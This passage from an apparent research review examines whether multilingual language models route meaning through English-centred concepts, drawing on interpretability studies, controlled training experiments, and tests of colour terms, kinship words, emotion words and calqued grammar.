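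Some concepts converge much more than others. Mathewson scored each concept by the average similarity of its vectors across languages, and the scores ranged from 0.91 for "night" to 0.12 for "louse". Words for people averaged 0.77, while pronouns and similar words averaged only 0.45. Some low scores probably reflect real differences in meaning. Many languages, for instance, have one word for a "we" that includes the listener and another for a "we" that doesn't. Other low scores come from English words with more than one meaning, such as "bark", which can refer to a tree's covering or a dog's sound, or from rarity, since people seldom write about lice online.

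The concepts' positions also resemble patterns in human languages. Pairs of concepts that share a word in at least three language families lie closer together than pairs that never do. The main direction of variation among eleven colour words correlated at 0.93 with the order in which Berlin and Kay said languages acquire them. But the colour test gives all 135 languages the eleven categories of English, whatever categories their speakers use, so the shared ordering is weak evidence of where each language puts its boundaries. NLLB-200 is also a favourable case because its developers trained it to translate, and giving translations similar vectors helps with that.

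### Newer and Chinese-trained models

English might be less prominent in models from Chinese developers. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They looked for passages that a model translates well between one pair of languages, such as Hindi into English, but badly between another, such as Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the last token's hidden state from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they copied the state from a good translation of a different passage. If both states had the same effect, that effect could not depend on the passage's content.

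When the good run translated into English, copying its state into layer 16 of Gemma 3 made the model switch to English. The match with an English reference translation improved by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale, whichever passage the state came from. The passage's content began to matter at layer 17. This was clearest in a four-choice reading test, where copying the state from the right passage gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With a state from another passage, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

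For most other target languages, the switch began only in later layers, and it rarely happened for close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk. The table lists the layer where each effect began.

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

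Qwen3.5 shows the same sequence as the two American models. Qian and Scherrer interpret the first step as a default to English, but the copied states in that test came from prompts that asked for English. The results show that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for most other languages, but they don't quite show that a Qwen model writing Chinese goes through English first. Takase and Honda estimate that Qwen3.5's predecessor, Qwen 3, learned mostly from English, so a bias towards English in Qwen3.5 would not be surprising.

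Qian and Scherrer also tried to cause the switch in Gemma 3 by changing interpretable features instead of whole hidden states. Changing the features tied to each language had no effect, whereas using whole hidden states switched 76–97% of outputs to English. Anthropic's study of Claude relied on similar features, so it may have missed some of English's influence.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens to show that, as the models began their written reasoning, Qwen 3 shifted to English in earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese. Yet Takase and Honda found that Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 solved school mathematics problems at least as well when reasoning in Chinese as in English, so English in the middle layers evidently doesn't prevent good reasoning in Chinese.

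*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compared hidden states across languages in a reasoning model based on Qwen. Languages with a lot of training text had states more similar to the English ones, which the paper interprets as convergence on an English-centred route. But every comparison was with English, so those languages could be just as similar to one another and share a centre that isn't specifically English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared representations in models trained without English.

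### What the nearest word leaves out

Much of the evidence for English in the middle layers depends on the logit lens, and other ways of reading the same hidden states show less English. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared three methods. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which adds a correction for each layer, fitted so that the layer predicts the model's final output. The third maps where the hidden states for text in each language tend to lie, then checks which language's region a new state falls into, without converting any states to words.

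They tested the three methods on exam-style questions in ten languages other than English. In the later layers, the ordinary logit lens gave much more probability to English than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question. The gap was especially large for Llama 3.1 between halfway and three-quarters of the way through its layers, where the ordinary lens still showed a good deal of English but the position-based method already favoured the question's language. Instruction-tuned models gave broadly the same results as their base versions.

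Neither the tuned lens nor the position-based method proves that the English signal is an illusion. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because fitting it to the final output would train it to skip any English stage. The position-based method is trained on text in known languages, so it may respond to traces of the input language even where the meaning is shared. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method picks up a different aspect of the hidden state, and that there is no known correct answer to check them against. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report are therefore best read as how often an English word is the easiest to recover, not as how much of the model's processing is in English.

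Even knowing exactly which word a hidden state is nearest to would not settle which concept the model has. In a toy model, hidden states have only two numbers, and the output vectors are $(1,0)$ for "uncle" and $(-1,0)$ for "flower". The hidden states $(3,2)$ and $(3,-2)$ both score 3 for "uncle" and −3 for "flower", so the logit lens gives "uncle" a probability of 99.8% in both cases. But the second number could record whether the uncle is the mother's brother or the father's, and later layers could use it to choose the right word in Northern Sami. In a real model, every direction has some effect on the logit lens's output, but most of the hidden state in Llama 2's middle layers has little effect.

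A model that had lost the distinction between kinds of uncle would give the same reading. Likewise, a middle-layer state near "flower" could have the boundaries of the English concept, those of Chinese 花, or some mixture. Patching has a similar limitation, because a patch counts as a success whenever the model outputs the right word, and "book" is the right word under any reasonable concept of a book.

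There is some evidence that English can affect content as well as labels. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, asked models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan (April). On questions like this, they found that the middle layers first favoured an answer from the culture of the language that dominated those layers, and later layers moved towards the right one. The question set was small, and a school calendar is a fact rather than a category. To test whether a model has the English concept of an uncle, researchers would have to ask it about particular relatives and see which ones it treats alike.

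## What changes in the shared space when the languages in training change

Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 differ in developer, vocabulary and size as well as training languages, so comparing them cannot show whether English text causes the English in their middle layers. Bayazit and colleagues found that the pattern of languages across the layers varied greatly between models but little between subjects such as science and the arts. To isolate the effect of the training languages, researchers train small models that differ only in those languages, or follow one model as it learns.

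### Models trained with less English, or none

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained four 12-layer models on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of each model's text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They trained a fifth model on those four languages without English.

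The researchers broke down each model's activity into features, much as Anthropic did with Claude, and scored how evenly each feature responds to the five languages. Suppose that feature $f$ is active in $A_l$ passages in language $l$, out of a sample with equally many passages in each language. Then

$$p_l=\frac{A_l}{\sum_{l'}A_{l'}},\qquad H(f)=-\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l\ln p_l$$

The score $H$, a normalised entropy, is 1 for a feature that is active equally often in all five languages and 0 for a feature that is active in only one. A feature with 90% of its active passages in English and 2.5% in each of the other four languages scores 0.29.

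In all four mixtures, the average score was low in the first layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell towards the output. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A shared space therefore doesn't require English, or any dominant language. It may require some depth, since the score stayed about the same from layer to layer in a set of 4-layer models, although those were also trained on simpler text.

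A high score shows that a feature is active in several languages, but not that it responds to the same meaning in each. For example, a feature that detected the end of a sentence would also score high. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also traced the features behind particular predictions, such as the word that follows "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four". The middle layers used features common to all five languages for this prediction, whereas prepositions depended mostly on features of one language.

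The share of English had a clearer effect on whether the models could use the common features in other languages. Harrasse and colleagues asked the models for the opposite of "men". In the model trained on 90% English, a group of features linking men and women was missing when the prompt was in Arabic, and the model answered wrongly. When they added those features by hand, it answered correctly. In the model trained on 50% English, the features appeared in Arabic without being added. Arabic was also at a disadvantage because the models' vocabulary splits its words into 1.97 pieces on average, compared with 1.53 for English, and the first few layers had to reassemble them.

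Harrasse and colleagues also report that as the share of English grows, the overlap between features specific to other languages and features specific to English rises from 77% to 84%. But they count a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. A feature can therefore be specific to two languages only if each accounts for exactly half of those passages, so it is hard to see how this definition could produce such large overlaps or what the trend means.

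### How early the shared space appears

Körner and colleagues looked for the shared space in 26 saved versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, from early in its training to the end. They used the same kind of patching as Dumas and colleagues, but with 398 nouns, including abstract ones. In one test, they averaged the hidden states for "curtain" from prompts to translate between languages such as Finnish, Polish and Spanish, then put that average into a prompt to translate French *triomphe* ("triumph") into English. The intended output was "curtain".

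For most language pairs, the patched model produced the intended word at least as often as it did when simply asked to translate that word. This was already true of EuroLLM's first saved version, which had processed about 48 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the total.

To test whether a model begins with English concepts and attaches other languages to them later, Körner and colleagues also used hidden states from prompts that only copied an English word. When the output was in English, these states worked best at first, though the averages from other languages were not far behind. When the output was in Chinese or Russian, the English states worked no better than the averages and sometimes worse. So there is little sign of a long English-only stage in EuroLLM.

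Patching improved English output the most, then Chinese, then Russian, which is also the order of their shares in the training text. During the last tenth of training, the developers reduced the share of English and added translations directly between other languages. Translation involving Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian improved at that point, but the change in languages may not be the cause, because the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4%.

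Patching sometimes changed which sense of a word the model translated. Spanish *mañana* means both "morning" and "tomorrow", and French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model translated them as "morning" and "avocado", but the patched model wrote "tomorrow" and "attorney". Averaging across languages had removed a combination of senses specific to one language and kept the sense that the others shared. The researchers, not the model, did the averaging, but the result illustrates what a community could lose if a model's concepts were averages.

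The result was different in OLMo-2, which was trained on English text that accidentally included some other languages. States from English prompts were generally more effective than averages from other languages, especially at the beginning of training, though the averages also worked and improved as training went on. A model trained almost entirely on English may therefore form a shared space that initially suits English best.

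### Models centred on other languages

If a shared space forms without English, the English words in Llama 2's middle layers probably reflect its training text. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2 with BLOOM, which was trained mostly on non-English text. They asked both models factual questions, such as the capital of Canada, in several languages. In both models, hidden states for the same question in different languages grew more similar towards the middle layers, where their average similarity reached about 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. But even when the question was in Chinese, the logit lens showed mostly English words in Llama 2 and a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other Latin-alphabet languages in BLOOM.

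Zhong and colleagues made a similar comparison for Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese. When the models filled in missing Japanese words, the middle layers showed English in Llama 2, both languages in Swallow and almost only Japanese in LLM-jp. When LLM-jp filled in a French word, its middle layers showed more English than Japanese, and when it filled in a Chinese word, they showed more Japanese. Zhong, Liu and colleagues later found much the same contrast in models specialised in Chinese, French and Arabic (*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, 2025).

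Vocabulary probably explains part of the difference. LLM-jp has 96,867 tokens, while Llama 2 has 32,000. Zhong and colleagues calculated a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a Japanese word that Llama 2 splits into more pieces will tend to get a lower probability, whatever concept the hidden state represents.

Still, the content of the middle layers changed along with their language. On the question of when the Japanese school year starts, Llama 2's middle layers favoured September. That answer appeared in only one layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp's. The questions in the later study referred to "our country" without naming it, so only the language of the question indicated which country was meant. When asked in Japanese for the longest river, an English-centred model leaned towards the Mississippi in its middle layers and still gave an inappropriate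 final answer. The Japanese-centred models did better on such questions. A model's main training language can therefore influence how it interprets a vague prompt.

### Sharing a space and arranging the concepts in it

Whether languages share a space is a separate question from how the concepts in it are arranged. The arrangement is the set of distances between concepts, such as how far "wedding dress" is from "white" and from "red". A bilingual model could give the English and Chinese words for every concept identical hidden states and still place "wedding dress" closer to "red" than a model trained only on English does.

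In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models on two copies of English that differed only in the code number given to each token. The models therefore had no direct evidence that two numbers stood for the same token. They learned a similar arrangement of tokens for each copy, but did not match the tokens in one copy with their counterparts in the other.

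To test whether knowledge passed between languages, Gaber and colleagues added invented facts to the training text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". They varied how often each fact appeared in language $A$ and in language $B$, then fitted the model's accuracy on questions in $A$:

$$\text{accuracy}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ count the appearances of the fact in each language. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ measures how much an appearance in $B$ helps compared with one in $A$. It was about zero between the two copies of English. It was 0.9% in a small model of English and Arabic, so stating a fact a hundred times in Arabic helped about as much in English as stating it once in English. It was 1.9% for English and Russian, and rose to 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters.

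The two studies trained and tested their models differently, which may explain why these numbers seem to contradict the early shared space in EuroLLM. EuroLLM's developers included translated texts that show which sentences correspond, while Gaber and colleagues made sure that no document appeared in both English and Arabic. They also tested specific facts about invented companies rather than common nouns. Still, their bilingual models predicted English slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone, so something carried over from Arabic even though the facts did not.

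Forcing the languages to share tokens raised the ratio. It reached 82.7% when Gaber and colleagues made half of each token's embedding identical in the two copies of English. For Arabic, they replaced each word with an English one from a dictionary, which raised the ratio to as much as 12.6%. The replacement has to be one-to-one so that a program can turn the text back into Arabic. Arabic has separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, so at most one of them can become "uncle".

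### English concepts in bilingual models

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether training on a second language changes how a model arranges English concepts. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, with the same design, vocabulary and source of English text. Some learned only English, while others also learned Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

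The hidden states of two separately trained models can't be compared directly, because each model has its own coordinates. Mukherjee and colleagues handled this as follows:

1. Take 3,000 common English words and find the rotation (or reflection) that brings their positions in one model as close as possible to their positions in the other. This changes the coordinates but leaves all distances within the model intact.
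2. Choose 1,000 other English concepts, from areas such as kinship, food, religion and law.
3. Draw a line in each model between the two ends of a contrast, such as white and red, or individualism and collectivism. There are 50 of these contrasts.
4. Measure where each concept falls along each line in both models, and average the differences.

For the contrast $i$, this gives

$$D_i=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{w}\left|\langle x_w^a,u_i^a\rangle-\langle x_w^b,u_i^b\rangle\right|$$

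where $x_w^a$ is the position of concept $w$ in model $a$ and $u_i^a$ is the direction from one end of the contrast to the other. Even two English-only models will differ somewhat if they start from different random numbers, known as seeds. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore subtracted the average difference between such models, and reported only the excess.

A bilingual model has to train for longer than its English-only partner to see as much English. The researchers compared the two at equal training time and at equal amounts of English, using both shared and separate English documents in each case. The baseline in the table is the average difference between English-only models.

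| What the two models have in common | English documents | Baseline | Median excess | Excess as share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | shared | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | separate | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training | shared | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training | separate | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

The excess was positive for all eight languages in all four comparisons. It was close to zero in the token embeddings, grew through the middle layers and shrank towards the output, but stayed above its starting level. So the second language had the most influence in the layers where other studies find the shared space. If this holds for larger models, English speakers don't get a purely English ontology either, because the other languages in training shift the concepts the model uses in English.

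The effect is small, however. Changing the random seed moved English concepts six to fourteen times as far as adding a language did. The baseline for seed changes comes from only three pairs of English-only models, and those comparisons varied with a standard deviation of 0.18 or 0.30, about as large as most of the excesses over the baseline. All eight languages were measured against the same baseline, so the 32 positive results are not independent.

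The two kinds of comparison also don't establish what causes the excess, because longer training could explain it when the amount of English is equal, and less English could explain it when total training is equal. Comparing English-only models trained for different lengths of time would show how much each factor contributes. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that different languages moved the same concept in opposite directions, which extra training alone would not obviously cause. But they used only one seed for each bilingual condition, and random variation would also move concepts in different directions.

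As a control, the researchers repeated the test with 100 words for physical things, including parts of the body. These words should have moved less if the second language mainly changed cultural associations, but they moved at least as much, with an average excess of 0.48 compared with 0.39 for the main concepts. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the change is not specific to culture. Body parts are an imperfect control, since many languages use one word for both the hand and the arm, but the result rules out the possibility that Chinese text changes only a model's cultural concepts, such as weddings.

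The contrasts limit what the test can show about ontologies. The researchers wrote them in English, and another community might not see "prayer" and "reason", or "pilgrimage" and "tourism", as opposites. The test also measures only a concept's position between two English words, not its boundaries. A bilingual model could move "uncle" closer to "elder" and still apply it to the same relatives.

### Larger models

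The models in these controlled experiments are far smaller than the ones people use, and it isn't clear whether larger models share more or less between languages. Anthropic found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports the opposite for Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Qwen's middle layers were more alike across languages in the 3-billion-parameter version than in the 32-billion-parameter one. Pushing the smaller Qwen's hidden states towards English made its answers more accurate. On some tests, doing the same to the larger Qwen made its answers more consistent between languages but less accurate, perhaps because a larger model has room to store information separately for each language.

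Similar hidden states across languages may not mean much. In *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) averaged Qwen3's hidden states over each sentence and compared the result with the average for its English translation. In the middle layers, the similarity was close to 0.9 for every language, including Guarani, a South American language. Yet the model's translations into English scored 36.9 out of 100 from German and only 5.4 from Guarani.

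Sakajo and colleagues then linked the tokens of each sentence into a tree according to how close their hidden states were. The trees resembled the English ones more in German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian than in Guarani and two other languages with little training text. Further training on Japanese changed the Japanese trees but left them about as different from the English ones as before. The average of a sentence's hidden states can therefore be nearly the same in two languages while the relations between its words differ.

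## Whether models keep distinctions that English does not make

Hindi has five words for relatives whom English speakers call "uncle". A father's elder brother is *tau*, a father's younger brother is *chacha*, and a mother's brother is *mama*. The husband of a father's sister is *phupha*, and the husband of a mother's sister is *mausa*. A model that had only the English concept could have all five words in its vocabulary and still mix them up. Similar hidden states across languages can't rule this out, so researchers have tested models directly on such distinctions.

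A model may keep a distinction only in part. It might recognise *tau* as the right word in a list, but fail to produce it when a user asks for a Hindi birthday message to "my father's elder brother". Or it might use the right word when the user specifies the relationship, but when the user writes only "my uncle", pick one of Hindi's five words for uncle without asking which uncle they mean.

### Colour words

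Russian speakers call darker blues *siniy* and lighter ones *goluboy*, and have no single basic word for both. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 makes the same split. They gave it the hex code (a six-character code for a colour on a screen) of each of the 330 chips in the World Color Survey. For each chip, they asked ten times which of 15 basic colour names, listed in random order, fitted best. They then repeated the test in Russian. For comparison, 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers looked at the colours and chose from a list in the same way. The table gives the number of chips for which each Russian word was the most common answer.

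| Russian word | GPT-4 | Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| *siniy* (darker blue) | 18 | 29 |
| *goluboy* (lighter blue) | 33 | 26 |
| *fioletovy* (violet) | 27 | 32 |
| *lilovy* (lilac) | 20 | 18 |

GPT-4 used *goluboy* for more chips than people did, but it still distinguished the two blues. Its agreement with Russian speakers was 0.54 on the adjusted Rand index, which has a maximum of 1, and its agreement with English speakers was 0.59. Agreement between two groups of English speakers in different experiments was about 0.74. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so GPT-4 was not simply applying English categories and translating the labels. However, the Russian list included both words for blue, so the test shows only that GPT-4 could choose between them.

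In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed plain squares in 957 colours to six models that accept images, and asked them in ten languages to name each colour without a list to choose from. All six models shared 22 colour names in Chinese and 21 in English, but only 13 in Spanish and six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. Speakers of the last three languages have more than a third as many colour words as English speakers, so Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the difference to training data.

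The counts exaggerate the problem because a name drops out if even one model never uses it, so a single model with weak Italian can shrink the Italian list. The counts also don't show whether a model applies the names to the right colours.

Models can fail at English colour naming too. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, gave 39 models the World Color Survey chips, as numbers or as images, along with a list of English colour words. Only Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 came close to the way English speakers divide the chips. Two others, versions of Olmo 2 and Qwen 2.5, produced categories that looked more like those of unwritten languages in the survey, although they were trained on vast amounts of English and presumably almost nothing in those languages. So a model that misses a Russian distinction is not necessarily using English categories instead.

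A second experiment suggests another cause, which is that some models lose fine distinctions whatever language those distinctions come from. Imel and Zaslavsky assigned invented words to colours at random, showed a model some of the pairs and asked it to name all 330 colour chips. They used a sample of its answers as the examples for the next round, and repeated this many times. The random systems became more orderly and more like human ones, as they do when people learn invented colour words from one another. But only Gemini 2.0 ended up with systems as varied in complexity as those of human languages. The other models drifted towards simple systems.

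### Selecting and writing kinship terms

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested models' recognition and production of the same kinship words. They chose 25 family relationships that have their own word in Hindi, Tamil or Korean, and asked five models to write short birthday messages and wedding invitations in each language. The prompts stated the relationship in full, as in "my father's elder brother". An answer passed if it contained an accepted word for that relative in the language's own script. Two native speakers of each language checked the accepted words.

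The table gives the percentage of answers that passed, calculated from the failure counts that Pardasani and Singh report.

| Model | Hindi | Korean | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 73 | 77 | 67 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55 | 49 | 43 |
| Sarvam-M | 45 | 30 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31 | 42 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 0 | 35 |

GPT-OSS and Llama also answered multiple-choice questions about the same relationships, with four options in the target language. GPT-OSS chose the right word in 91% of the questions it answered, but wrote an accepted word in 36% of its messages about those relatives. Llama chose the right word in 78% and wrote an accepted word in 24%.

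Part of Llama's gap comes from trouble with scripts rather than with kinship. It answered every Korean question correctly, yet none of its 162 Korean messages contained any Korean characters. It wrote Korean words in Latin letters and mixed them with English explanations. GPT-OSS had no such trouble, so something else must explain its failures.

The multiple-choice questions were also easier than they might seem. In the Tamil question about a father's younger brother, all three wrong options were words for women, so a model with no finer concept than "uncle" could have found the answer. GPT-OSS still chose the word for a husband's sister. The Hindi version was harder because *tau* was among the options, and both models correctly chose *chacha*. Pardasani and Singh therefore describe the gap as a difference between test formats, not as proof that the models know the words.

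The scoring could wrongly reject a message that used a regional or inflected form missing from the list, and it could wrongly accept one that addressed the wrong relative but mentioned the right word in an explanation. Still, 52% of the failed answers contained another kinship word from the lists, so many of the errors probably involve the wrong relative.

GPT-OSS wrote *dadiji*, "father's mother", in a message to a maternal grandmother, who should be called *naniji*. A model with only the English concept of a grandmother would make this mistake, because the Hindi words in the benchmark require choosing a side of the family, but so could a model that distinguishes the two and has seen *dadiji* far more often. Across five pairs of relatives that differ only in the side of the family, GPT-OSS was 90 percentage points more accurate in Hindi on the father's side. For GLM-5.1, the difference was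 3 points.

Tamil is a useful check because it uses the same word for both sides in four of the five pairs. Accuracy should therefore be equal, but across all models it was 9 points higher on the father's side, so differences of about that size could be noise. The average difference in Korean was only 4 points. Some models thus do better on the father's side in Hindi, but this is not a general result of learning from English.

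### English meanings in other languages' words

A model can also give a foreign word meanings that only its English translation has. The French word *cravate* means "necktie". *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) quotes a model's French sentence about trees bound together with *cravates*. The sentence makes sense only if *cravate* can mean anything English speakers call a "tie".

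They tested 16 models for this kind of error, which they call spilling:

1. Take the 100 English words with the most meanings in WordNet, a dictionary database.
2. Have GPT-4o translate each word into nine languages.
3. Ask each model, in the language concerned, for five distinct meanings of the translated word, with three examples of each.
4. Have another model compare the meanings with dictionary entries in that language. The spilling rate is the percentage that it rejects.

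The average ranged from 41% for Llama 3.1 8B to 20% for the Swiss model Apertus 70B. Apertus comes from the universities where Badanin and colleagues work. The table gives the rates for five of the models.

| Model | French | German | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 33 | 47 | 41 | 54 | 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19 | 20 | 33 | 17 | 21 | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 20 | 19 | 42 | 23 | 27 | 24 |
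| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 19 | 44 | 23 | 31 | 23 |
| Apertus 70B | 15 | 12 | 34 | 13 | 27 | 37 |

These rates don't indicate how often models misuse words in ordinary writing. Few people could list five meanings of *cravate*, so the task pushes a model to invent some. The rates are more useful for comparing models, but they also depend on the dictionaries used. Most of the models did worse in Spanish than in Hindi, although Spanish has far more text online, and Badanin and colleagues suggest that their Spanish dictionary entries may be less complete. The judging model agreed with native speakers 77% of the time.

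The Llama models' rejected meanings were translated into English and checked against an English dictionary to find out whether the errors came from English. About 70% were valid there. This is good evidence of English influence, but the figure probably overstates it. The test uses the English words with the most meanings, so even a random guess has an unusually good chance of matching one.

### Words without a translation

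Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, found that words with no English translation usually lie further from English words than other words do in the embeddings of multilingual language models. If training had merged every Korean emotion word with the nearest English one, the words with no translation should lie about as close to English words as the others.

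They used 19 Korean emotion adjectives with no single-word English translation and 27 English ones with no Korean translation, such as "lovesick". For comparison, they took more than 200 adjectives in each language that do have a translation. They put each word into the sentence "I am X" or its Korean equivalent, and took its hidden states from models trained only on Korean and English. Then they found the most similar word in the other language, using the measure

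$$s(x,y)=2\cos(x,y)-r(x)-r(y)$$

Here $\cos(x,y)$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for $x$ and $y$, $r(x)$ is the average similarity of $x$ to its ten nearest words in the other language, and $r(y)$ is the same for $y$. Subtracting $r(x)$ and $r(y)$ prevents a word that is close to many words from looking like a good translation of all of them.

Jung and colleagues repeated the comparison in 4,000 versions of the vectors, which differed in the model, the layer, the mathematical adjustments and the sample of words. Words without a translation tended to score lower in 94% of the versions for Korean and 97% for English. A classifier that combined the scores identified 18 of the 19 Korean words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but it also wrongly flagged a fair number of words that do have translations. The English word it missed was "lovesick", perhaps because averaging the vectors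 for the parts of a compound loses the meaning of the whole.

The models evidently keep some trace of the difference between a word with an English equivalent and one without. But a word's distance from its nearest English neighbour doesn't show what meaning the model has learned for it, and rare words could be further away just because the model learned them badly. Jung and colleagues also took their vectors from the first layer or the last few, and did not test the middle layers. A Korean word could be distinct at both ends of the model and still lose part of its meaning in the shared concept space.

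Earlier work on emotion words seemed to show such a loss. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 271 English emotion words into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They measured the distance from each emotion, such as joy, to every other emotion in each language, then correlated the English distances with those in each other language. They did this first with a separate model for each language, and then with XLM-RoBERTa, a single model trained on about a hundred languages.

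| Compared with English | Separate models | One multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

Emotion words in other languages were arranged much more like the English ones in the multilingual model than in single-language models. The English arrangement changed less, with a correlation of 0.76 between the English-only and multilingual models, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 for the other languages. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training anchors other languages' emotion words to English.

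Different developers built the separate models from different text, which would make their arrangements less alike even if the emotions were the same. Starting from an English list also biases the comparison. Its 271 words translated into only 210 different Chinese words, and a Chinese emotion with no English name could not appear. The study therefore measures how models arrange English emotions in four languages, while the Korean study measures whether words outside that list stay distinct. A model's arrangement can be close to the English one overall and still keep such words distinct.

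### Using a distinction unasked

The closest test of whether models use these distinctions without being asked is a second set of prompts by Pardasani and Singh, which said only "my uncle", "my aunt" or "my grandmother". A careful reply would ask which relative the user meant or offer several words. Their counts imply that about three quarters of the 2,190 replies contained at least one kinship word from the lists, so at most about a quarter can have asked a question without offering any of those words. But a reply that offered all five Hindi words for "uncle" would also count among the three quarters. The scoring doesn't separate such replies from those that used *chacha* without mentioning the alternatives, although this difference matters most to the user.

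Havaldar and colleagues tested whether models apply a culture's emotional norms without being asked to. They put 19 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, such as how the model would feel if guests kept their shoes on in its home. Each question had an English version that named a country, as in "You live in Japan", and a version in the local language that named no country, so the model had to infer the culture. Two fluent speakers of each language rated the replies. For Chinese and Japanese, they found the replies in the local language less appropriate than the English ones.

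In one example, GPT-4 answered that confronting a friend in the friend's home would feel nervous and anxious when the prompt was in English and mentioned Japan, but fun and exciting when the prompt was in Japanese. The Japanese prompt used *taiketsu* for "confront", which can also mean a contest between rivals, so GPT-4 may have been answering a different question. The study also used only eight raters and two old models, so its evidence is limited. Jung and colleagues summarise more recent work by Lee and colleagues (2025), which reported that models trained mainly on English have difficulty replying appropriately to situations involving Korean emotion words with no English equivalent.

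The tests suggest that models do best when they choose from given options, worse when they have to supply the word, and worse again when nobody has mentioned the distinction. A comparison of the same models on the same words supports the first drop, but the evidence for the second comes from studies of different models and subjects.

### Missing data or a shared space

These failures could come from a shortage of text in the language or from a shared concept space that leans towards English. A shortage should make a model generally unreliable in the language, whereas an English-leaning space should produce errors that specifically reflect English, even in languages with plenty of text.

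The models simply used fewer colour names in Italian and Portuguese, which fits a shortage of text better than a shared space. Llama's missing Korean script is also a problem of writing the language, because the model chose the right Korean word every time. By contrast, the English meanings of *cravate* fit the shared space, because French is one of the best-represented languages online and the error follows the boundaries of an English word.

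Grammar offers a cleaner way to separate the two explanations. French speakers say *Je joue du violoncelle*, literally "I play of the cello". A word-for-word copy of the English sentence, *Je joue le violoncelle*, sounds wrong. In *I play of the cello*, Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,583 pairs of sentences like these in seven languages and measured which one each of 39 models finds more likely. Their score for a sentence $S$ of length $|S|$ is

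$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S)=\frac{\log p(S)-\log p_{\mathrm{uni}}(S)}{|S|}$$

where $p(S)$ is the probability that the model gives the sentence and $p_{\mathrm{uni}}(S)$ is the probability expected from the frequencies of its words alone. The score therefore doesn't reward a sentence for being short or using common words. No prompt draws attention to the choice, so this is also a test of unasked use, though of grammar and not of word meaning.

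The models often scored the English-style sentence higher, especially in languages such as German, Japanese and Chinese. They made fewer such errors when the test was in English and the wrong construction came from another language. These results could simply mean that the models are best at English, so Nakai and colleagues ran a control in which every sentence was in Japanese, but the wrong version copied a construction from English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese or Chinese. The models were worse at rejecting the copies of English than the others. Weak Japanese would explain errors in general, but not this difference.

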